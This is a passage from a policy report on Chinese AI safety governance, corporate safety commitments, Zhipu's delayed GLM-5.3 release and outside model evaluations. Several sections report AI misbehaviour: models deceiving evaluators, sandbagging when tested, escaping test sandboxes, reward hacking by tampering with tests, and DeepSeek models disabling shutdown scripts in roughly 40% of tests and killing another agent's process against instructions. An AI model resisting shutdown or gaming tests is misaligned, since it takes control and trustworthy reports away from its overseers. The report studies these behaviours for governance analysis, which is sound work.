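Officials copy language from Xi's speeches into documents that companies read, although the speeches are not law. The list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response from the 2025 Politburo session reappears in the Shanghai speech. Two months later, TC260 put Xi's sentence about human control into its principles almost word for word. But China Daily describes the phrase about preventing loss of control as part of a new principle in TC260's 2025 framework, which came ten months before Xi's speech. Xi was repeating an idea that TC260's experts had already made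 respectable, though this does not show that they persuaded him.

Xi also urged safeguards to keep AI under human control on a visit to the White House on 24 September 2026, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders disagreed in much the same way in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

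### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's framework shows in more detail how official thinking has changed. The committee has published a version every September since 2024, during the CAC's cybersecurity week. Each version classifies the risks of AI, pairs them with technical countermeasures and recommends wider governance measures. The three versions treat the main frontier risks differently:

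| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons misuse** | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Extremists could retrieve weapons knowledge through AI, so developers should keep sensitive data out of training | Attackers can order complex cyberattacks in plain language, and agents may start attacks themselves |
| **Open models** | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Criminals can use open models to train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
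| **Loss of control** | A future possibility | A governing principle, with emergency off-switches | Includes behaviour that researchers have already seen |

Version 1.0 already included frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted when that version was released. Version 2.0 discusses them more fully. It warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that the knowledge could spread, not that an AI system could escape. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that ordinary AI training takes in such knowledge.

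The main remedy in 2.0 is to keep sensitive data out of training. This would help stop models from memorising dangerous material, but it would do much less about models that look up documents while they answer. TC260 feared that terrorists might get the knowledge through this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation.

TC260 goes further on cyberattacks in 3.0. It warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons, and that an agent might, on its own initiative, attack a computer system to complete a legitimate task. It cites tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and broke out of the test environment.

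Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They found its countermeasure unsatisfying because TC260 only asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Version 3.0 is plainer about the weakness of open models' safeguards, but in the same paragraph TC260 criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. TC260 treats the choice between open and closed models as a trade-off, which suits a government that wants Chinese open models to spread.

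The framework has changed most on loss of control. Version 1.0 described it as something that might happen one day. In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing it a principle and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

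Version 3.0 lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the flaws of current models. It describes one model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, others that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, and one that broke out of its isolated environment into real outside systems to improve its test score. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models, so they are not evidence about Chinese AI in particular. They do show that China's standards experts now treat such behaviour as a real problem.

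Even so, 3.0 leaves room for both sides. TC260 describes innovation and development as the "first priority" and the prevention of risk as the starting point and purpose of governance. It asks for research into common international rules for catastrophic AI risks but does not propose any. Its idea of danger is also broader than frontier safety. It counts foreign export controls as an AI *anquan* risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

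### Grading risks without binding anyone

Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates as:

1. low risk
2. moderate risk
3. considerable risk
4. major risk
5. extremely serious risk

The level depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. This works well for applications, since an agent that runs part of a power grid deserves more attention than a museum's chatbot, even if both use the same model. It works less well for a powerful new model that only its developers can use, because that model could have very dangerous abilities and still score low for how widely it is used.

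In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 of the framework is "not mandatory" but gives regulators a benchmark for judging companies. Wen adds that following it may also help a company win its users' trust. Regulators can use voluntary guidance this way to put real pressure on a company, though the company can't be sure in advance how much of the guidance matters.

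TC260 can also turn guidance into standards quickly. It published the first framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the necessary standards four months later. By October 2025, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary risk guidance of the US standards institute, but expect China to move from guidance to binding rules much faster.

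Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less optimistic view of binding rules. It argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more since its generative AI regulation, and that the agency uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. The record since the article was published supports this view for frontier risks, because the rules that have moved fastest deal with labels and chatbots.

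China also lacks some of the tests that stricter rules would need. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said there was no routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### Is loss of control still a low priority?

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT ranked risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is. It judged that AGI escaping control would be extremely harmful, but that it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Leaks of personal data from chatbots ranked higher, at medium priority, because they do less harm but are likely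 and involve mature technology.

This is a reasonable way to divide one year's budget. It is less suitable for a danger that may take many years to prepare for, because if planners wait for the technology to mature, the warning could come too late. Concordia AI notes that CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was more surprised that the report left out nuclear, biological and chemical risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public.

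Official attitudes have changed since then. Concordia AI reports that CAICT added loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. On 10 September AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Four days later TC260 published version 3.0, which includes cases of deception and escape. These cases also weaken CAICT's reasons for its ranking, because they are evidence that some of the necessary behaviour exists before AGI does.

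CAICT does not appear to have published a new ranking, and the CAC cannot simply overrule CAICT, which answers to a different ministry. The 2025 ranking cannot be taken as official opinion at the end of 2026, but it would also be wrong to say that China now ranks loss of control as a high priority. The CAC's view probably matters more for future rules on models, since companies must file their models with it.

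### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, China had no obvious body to send to meetings with them. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a group of well-connected experts created one. Its leading figures were Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who all later signed the Shanghai Consensus. Chinese scientists had attended the Bletchley summit and signed a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction, which helped to make the subject respectable in China. In February 2025 the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris.

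CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its telephone number and address are both at Tsinghua. The authors were surprised that its members included an industrial research centre under the industry ministry that had little connection to AI. They suggest that the centre might provide administrative support or represent the interests of development. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

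The association's leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. They suspect that the government mainly wanted to take part in international discussions, and that concern about catastrophe mattered less. As a network, the association also let the Party avoid choosing one institution as the national authority on AI safety.

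The British institute is a government body with its own staff. It tests models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and studies how developers could make a structured argument that a system is safe. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. Some of its members did test models, but the quality of their work was sometimes unclear. Neither body can block a company from releasing a model, so they differ mostly in expertise and access. A British minister can ask the institute what it found in a new model, while a Chinese minister would have to ask one of CnAISDA's members.

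Singer and colleagues proposed judging the association's influence by whether top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. Leaders have engaged, and Xi spoke about loss of control a year later. Concrete domestic commitments have been much slower to appear.

### A working group and a clause in the law

The TC260 working group that Zhou Bowen chairs may do more than CnAISDA to change what companies have to do, because it drafts standards. On 4 April 2026 TC260 published six priorities for the year, which Concordia AI lists:

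- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's security practices are
- services that imitate human companions
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of the six explicitly mentions biological weapons or loss of control, though work on agents and guardrails could cover part of the danger. A 90-page TC260 report on agents concentrates on practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Although Zhou chairs the group, its first list of tasks is closer to the CAC's usual work than to his red lines.

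The revised Cybersecurity Law, a national law in force since January 2026, now contains a clause on AI. Concordia AI found that the clause commits China to both AI development and AI safety but creates no new binding obligations for developers. The clause also does not deal directly with AI-assisted cyberattacks. It may later serve as a legal basis for more specific rules.

### What companies legally have to do

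The binding rules are stricter than this record might suggest, but they deal mainly with other harms. The most important ones apply when a company offers a service to the public:

| Rule | What a company has to do | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation, 2023 | Assess a public chatbot's security and file its model with the CAC before launch | Forbidden or harmful content |
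| Labelling rules, 2025 | Mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with visible labels or hidden data | Deception and fraud |
| Companion chatbot rules | Meet set requirements, and offer no virtual partners to minors | Emotional dependence and harm to children |

Before filing, a company has to show that its model meets the pass marks in TC260's technical requirements of February 2024. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set that it should not answer, but no more than 5% in a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing the test with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

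Before launching a chatbot in China, a company has to prepare test questions, check its training data and satisfy a regulator. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind.

These tests reveal little about frontier risks, however. A model might refuse to criticise the Party and still help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous. There is some overlap, since the company must also teach its model to refuse questions about terrorism. But the company can pass without measuring whether the model gives useful help with a weapon or would resist shutdown.

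A second weakness is that the 2023 regulation exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it privately for research without filing it under that regulation. If developers ever lose control of a system, this could well happen inside the laboratory, before the CAC has seen it.

AI Safety in China found that the country's first national standards on AI security, from 2025, still concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The nearest thing to an exception is the ban on malicious code tools in October's draft export list. But the list controls who outside China can get a technology, and does not require developers to assess what a model can do before releasing it at home.

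So no binding Chinese rule appears to require developers to test frontier models for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the Asia Society similarly found that the authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and content. The CAC's warning and version 3.0 came later and suggest that officials now pay more attention to frontier risks, but they have not yet changed what companies must do.

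The CAC might not need to wait for the national AI law to change this. Companies already bring their public models to it before launch, and it expects those models to pass tests. It could add tests for dangerous biological knowledge, much as it now requires questions about politics. Laboratories would still need people who could write good tests and judge the answers, and models not released to the Chinese public would still fall outside the system.

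## What have Chinese AI companies promised and done about safety?

China has so little binding law on frontier risks that companies largely decide for themselves what to do about them. Several have signed promises, but few have published a plan for keeping them. The clearest case of a Chinese company acting on a frontier risk is Zhipu's decision in August 2026 to withhold the weights of its GLM-5.3 model.

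### Promises made in Seoul and at home

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's 01.AI, joined later. The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining these measures by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

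None of the three Chinese signatories met that deadline. In December 2025 the American evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. The twelve included firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

The Chinese industry's own pledge, from December 2024, has wider support at home. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the think tank CAICT, organised it, and 17 companies initially signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety.

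Companies that had not signed in Seoul, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed this pledge, but it is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. It sets no thresholds and doesn't commit companies to stop if a model proves dangerous. A company could red-team a model, find that it gives useful help with a weapon, and release it anyway without clearly violating the pledge.

### A framework that developers could borrow

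China does have a detailed frontier safety framework, but no commercial developer wrote it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It turns Zhou Bowen's yellow and red lines into three zones, each with consequences for the developer:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
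- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger protections and should control who uses the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework considers where people will use a model and who might misuse it, so a dangerous ability alone does not put the model in the red zone. A model that can write malicious code is less of a threat inside a sealed research facility than on a public website. Version 1.5 of the report on the laboratory's tests came out in February 2026 and covers cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

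The framework has the thresholds that the industry pledge lacks, and any Chinese company could easily adopt it. But it fits open-weight models badly, because the yellow zone depends on controlled deployment and a developer gives up that control by publishing a model's weights. Under the framework, a developer can therefore publish the weights only if the model is still below the yellow line.

### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

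Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this stage.

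The ability Zhipu calls "emergent" came partly from deliberate training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model then improved more than expected at the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu had not set out to double its previous score on that task.

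The scores in the model card show the difference:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

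The model card attributes Anthropic's scores to Claude Fable 5, while several news reports attribute the same scores to Claude Mythos 5. Either way, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Zhipu acknowledged this itself, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

Zhipu explained its methods in some detail. For CyberGym, it ran the model once on each of 1,507 tasks, removed the code's version history and blocked most of the internet so that the model could not look up the answers. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, points out that Zhipu adjusted the time limits in ExploitGym for how fast each model produces text, so they are not ordinary hours. Zhipu also does not list the American models among those it ran on that test, so the comparison in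 the last row is rougher than it looks.

### What happened during the two weeks

Zhipu presented the delay as its own decision. In its launch post, it acknowledged that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", meaning that attackers could use them as well as defenders (Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, WIRED). Security partners chosen by Zhipu would first evaluate the model in controlled settings while the company ran more safety tests and strengthened its safeguards.

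Zhipu described three safeguards, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). One system screened risky requests, another monitored the model as it worked, and Zhipu had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The other two safeguards run on a company's servers, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

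The public could use at least part of the model during the delay. Knight described a limited release to trusted partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API before the weights were available. Both accounts could be true if Zhipu sold general access but restricted the most sensitive functions. KrASIA says those functions were for selected partners and verified users. Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, apparently while it was still withholding those of the full model. People had already been using Flash anonymously under the name Ox Alpha.

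The staged release included some help for defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on launch day Zhipu opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The company also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tried using the model to find bugs and that its low cost should help defenders.

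But two weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws. Anthropic faced a similar problem in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building attacks, and that requirement has no end date, whereas Zhipu's restrictions on the weights ended when it published them.

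### What Zhipu did not say

The model card reports how well GLM-5.3 performs on 16 benchmarks but gives no results from the safety evaluation. It omits how often the model refused malicious requests, what the security partners found, and what Zhipu changed in response. It also doesn't specify what result would have led Zhipu to keep the weights private. This omission matters most because Zhipu had promised such a threshold in Seoul.

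Zhipu announced the approximate release date before the evaluation was complete, which suggests that it did not expect the results to change its plans. The weights came out in the last week of August; noze gives the date as the 25th, three days ahead of schedule. The safety work may have gone well, but nobody outside the company and its partners can tell without published results.

The licence adds one control, a Zhipu security review that some companies must pass before using GLM-5.3 commercially. It applies to companies whose business is giving others access to models and which, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. Zhipu decides what the review involves. Flash has no such condition. The review could make a very large cloud provider more careful, but it would not stop a criminal group, which would fall below the revenue threshold and be unlikely to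 follow the licence anyway. The condition may have as much to do with competition as with safety.

Zhipu acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times, and volunteers were already compressing both to run on smaller machines. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, later judged that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

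Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI was more positive. Wagner knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights, and saw this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. The two judgements can both be right, because the delay gave only about two weeks of protection against GLM-5.3 but also set a useful precedent. The next Chinese company with a dangerous model will have to explain any decision to do less.

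### Safety work at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published more about how its models can go wrong in training than about how people could misuse them. In its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek discusses reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to tamper with the tests.

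DeepSeek's first remedy for reward hacking was to use simple rules to mark answers in mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether they are right. A neural network that judges answers is easier to fool. DeepSeek did need one for more open-ended tasks, but it used the network's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

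Reward hacking is a harder problem with agents, which take many actions and so have more chances to cheat. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking by agents. Zhipu also worked on the problem when it trained GLM-5.3. It used a separate AI agent to grade the model's work, and accepted that agent's verdicts only if the agent passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

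Companies have a commercial reason to do this work, since a coding model that cheats on tests is a bad product. The work can still count as safety research, because a model that optimizes for its score instead of its developers' aims is a small version of the loss-of-control problem. This is one of the few areas where a company's interests and the cautious scientists' worries lead to the same research.

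DeepSeek also evaluated R1's safety in the *Nature* paper. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, similar to a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding a filter for risky conversations made it safer. The company warned that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make those plans more practical. It also noted that others could remove the protections by training the public model further.

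These admissions are candid, but the tests mostly covered harmful answers to users. The same month, the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had also tested its models internally for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is accurate, the company takes these dangers more seriously than it has shown publicly.

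### ByteDance and Moonshot

ByteDance has created a safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026. A department has staff and a budget, so it is harder to neglect than a signed pledge. Its value depends on whether it can delay a model that another part of the company wants to launch. ByteDance can act on such a department's findings more easily than Zhipu could, because ByteDance's Doubao models are closed.

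Two weeks later the newsletter reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for offensive cyber work. Limits on the company's own service may stop casual attackers, but they don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded since July. Zhipu restricted its model before publishing it, which is the more useful order for an open-weight developer.

### How Chinese and American disclosure compare

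The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Scores follow the American school scale, on which an A is about 4 and an F is 0.

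| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The big gap in this table is between three leading laboratories and everyone else. Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta, and all three Chinese companies were within 0.2 points of xAI. The Index therefore does not show that American companies in general are careful and Chinese ones are not. No company, including the three leaders, scored above a D on existential safety.

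The Index also gives heavy weight to disclosure. A company that tests for dangerous abilities but keeps the results private gets little more credit than one that never tests, which may have lowered DeepSeek's grade. The Institute has acknowledged that Chinese companies have less reason to write their own safety policies because the state already regulates them. That argument is fair for chatbot content but weak for frontier risks. The edition came out eight months before GLM-5.3 and did not grade ByteDance or Moonshot.

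### Why Chinese companies disclose so little

Chinese developers often blame a shortage of chips for gaps in their safety work. Graylin reports for the Asia Society that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that engineers at Chinese laboratories must do extra work to adapt their models to Chinese hardware. A shortage can explain why a company runs fewer tests, but not why it has no published policy. Zhipu had enough computing power to run thousands of cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, and publishing the results of a safety test requires none. xAI and Meta had plenty of chips, and their marks were no better.

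Commercial pressure better explains Zhipu's open releases. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that developers could get abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told reporters that Zhipu "remains on a completely unsustainable commercial footing", and that more use of its agents would increase its losses. Zhipu therefore needs attention from foreign developers, and a powerful open model is a good way to get it. Its shares had risen by more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, helped by enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. These pressures would make it hard for Zhipu to keep its next model's weights private for long.

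Cyber skills also help sell AI models. Zhipu advertised the ability that made GLM-5.3 dangerous and launched a code-scanning service based on it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same kind of ability, but because their models are closed, they can charge for access while restricting who gets it. A company that releases its model's weights can't restrict access in this way.

The weakness of the law probably matters most. Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Such companies will put their effort into the tests that regulators check. Consistent with this, Chinese developers pass demanding tests on forbidden content but publish little about weapons or loss of control.

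American companies published frontier safety policies before a law required them to. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Some of their founders and staff had worried about catastrophic risks for years. In China, many of the scientists with similar worries work at universities and state-backed laboratories, which do not decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model.

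The remaining possibility is that company leaders are less concerned. Graylin's contacts paid little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons, and he found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. His evidence comes from conversations during one conference, so it may miss work that companies do not publicize. Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's limits show that Chinese companies will act on cyberattacks, a danger they can measure with existing tests and that their customers already understand. They have taken much less visible action on biological weapons and loss of control. A company that waits for the same kind of evidence about those dangers may get it only after publishing a model's weights.

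## How do Chinese models fare in safety tests?

Chinese AI companies publish few safety results of their own, so most of the evidence about their models comes from outside testers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. Many of the 857 cannot have been frontier models, and companies may have tested others privately. The AI Safety Index adds little evidence, because DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its latest survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

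Outside testers measure whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it refuses when asked to do it, and how it behaves when working on its own. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a headline that calls a Chinese model "safe" or "unsafe" usually reflects only part of the evidence.

### Concordia AI's risk index

The most systematic Chinese effort is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assessed four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

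For each danger, a model receives a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses, resists manipulation or behaves honestly. The Risk Index combines the two, so it is highest for very capable, poorly protected models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This record can never fall, and it describes the riskiest models rather than the typical one.

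The safety results were poor across the industry:

| Test | What it measures | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
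| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 ways of getting round safeguards | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were the only model families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, and their risk indices stayed low for all four dangers. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. But the sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, from the American company xAI. As in the AI Safety Index, the clearest gap was between a few American laboratories and everyone else.

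Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Zhou Bowen uses his 45-degree line to warn about this imbalance.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. Developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but this does little about loss of control, because a model may cause trouble even during an ordinary task.

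In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform the month before, so changes in method may explain some of the increase. The two reports are compatible in any case, because risk can grow even as safeguards improve if dangerous skills outpace them.

Concordia AI has a stake in this debate, but its tests are much more useful than those of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, because it names the models. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 models from three companies and, as Ding noted, anonymised most of the results. Such tests can show that a weakness is common, but they don't let customers avoid the weakest model or rivals embarrass its developer. CAICT also belongs to a ministry that is responsible for helping the industry grow.

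### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

In late November 2026 Concordia AI published a much closer study of a single model, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia AI says in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. A tester hoping for more work from a client may still be lenient, but the findings are not especially flattering.

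The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, of which 16 test capability, 13 test behaviour and seven test resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Concordia AI added harmful manipulation to the four dangers the platform originally covered. It also compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

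V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The August version was also much safer than the April version. For example, it was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse at this than the other models.

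V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers tried to get round its safeguards. External guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But, as with GLM-5.3, people who download the weights can leave the guardrails out.

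*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. Two groups with different sponsors therefore found a similar weakness.

DeepSeek's decision to commission a public report is significant because the company had not published the frontier-risk tests it reportedly ran in 2025. However, the report has limited value as a safety measure because it came out more than three months after the model, too late to affect the release. Tencent did better on timing in November, when it had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before launch.

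### Models that resist being switched off

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But in tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, the rate was 12%.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found something similar in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on the model and says it received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

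That drop suggests the model was trying to finish its task and did not have a general aim of staying switched on. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". Still, even a 2% failure rate is high for an off switch. In another test, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. These failures are less dramatic than a planned escape, but they matter to anyone who runs many agents on shared computers.

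The near match between 39% and 40% is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests were different. Both groups warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested. Such a model might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat an obviously staged shutdown as a puzzle to solve. The results show that this behaviour is possible and fairly easy to provoke, but not how often it would happen at a company that uses DeepSeek.

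### How good are Chinese models at cyberattacks?

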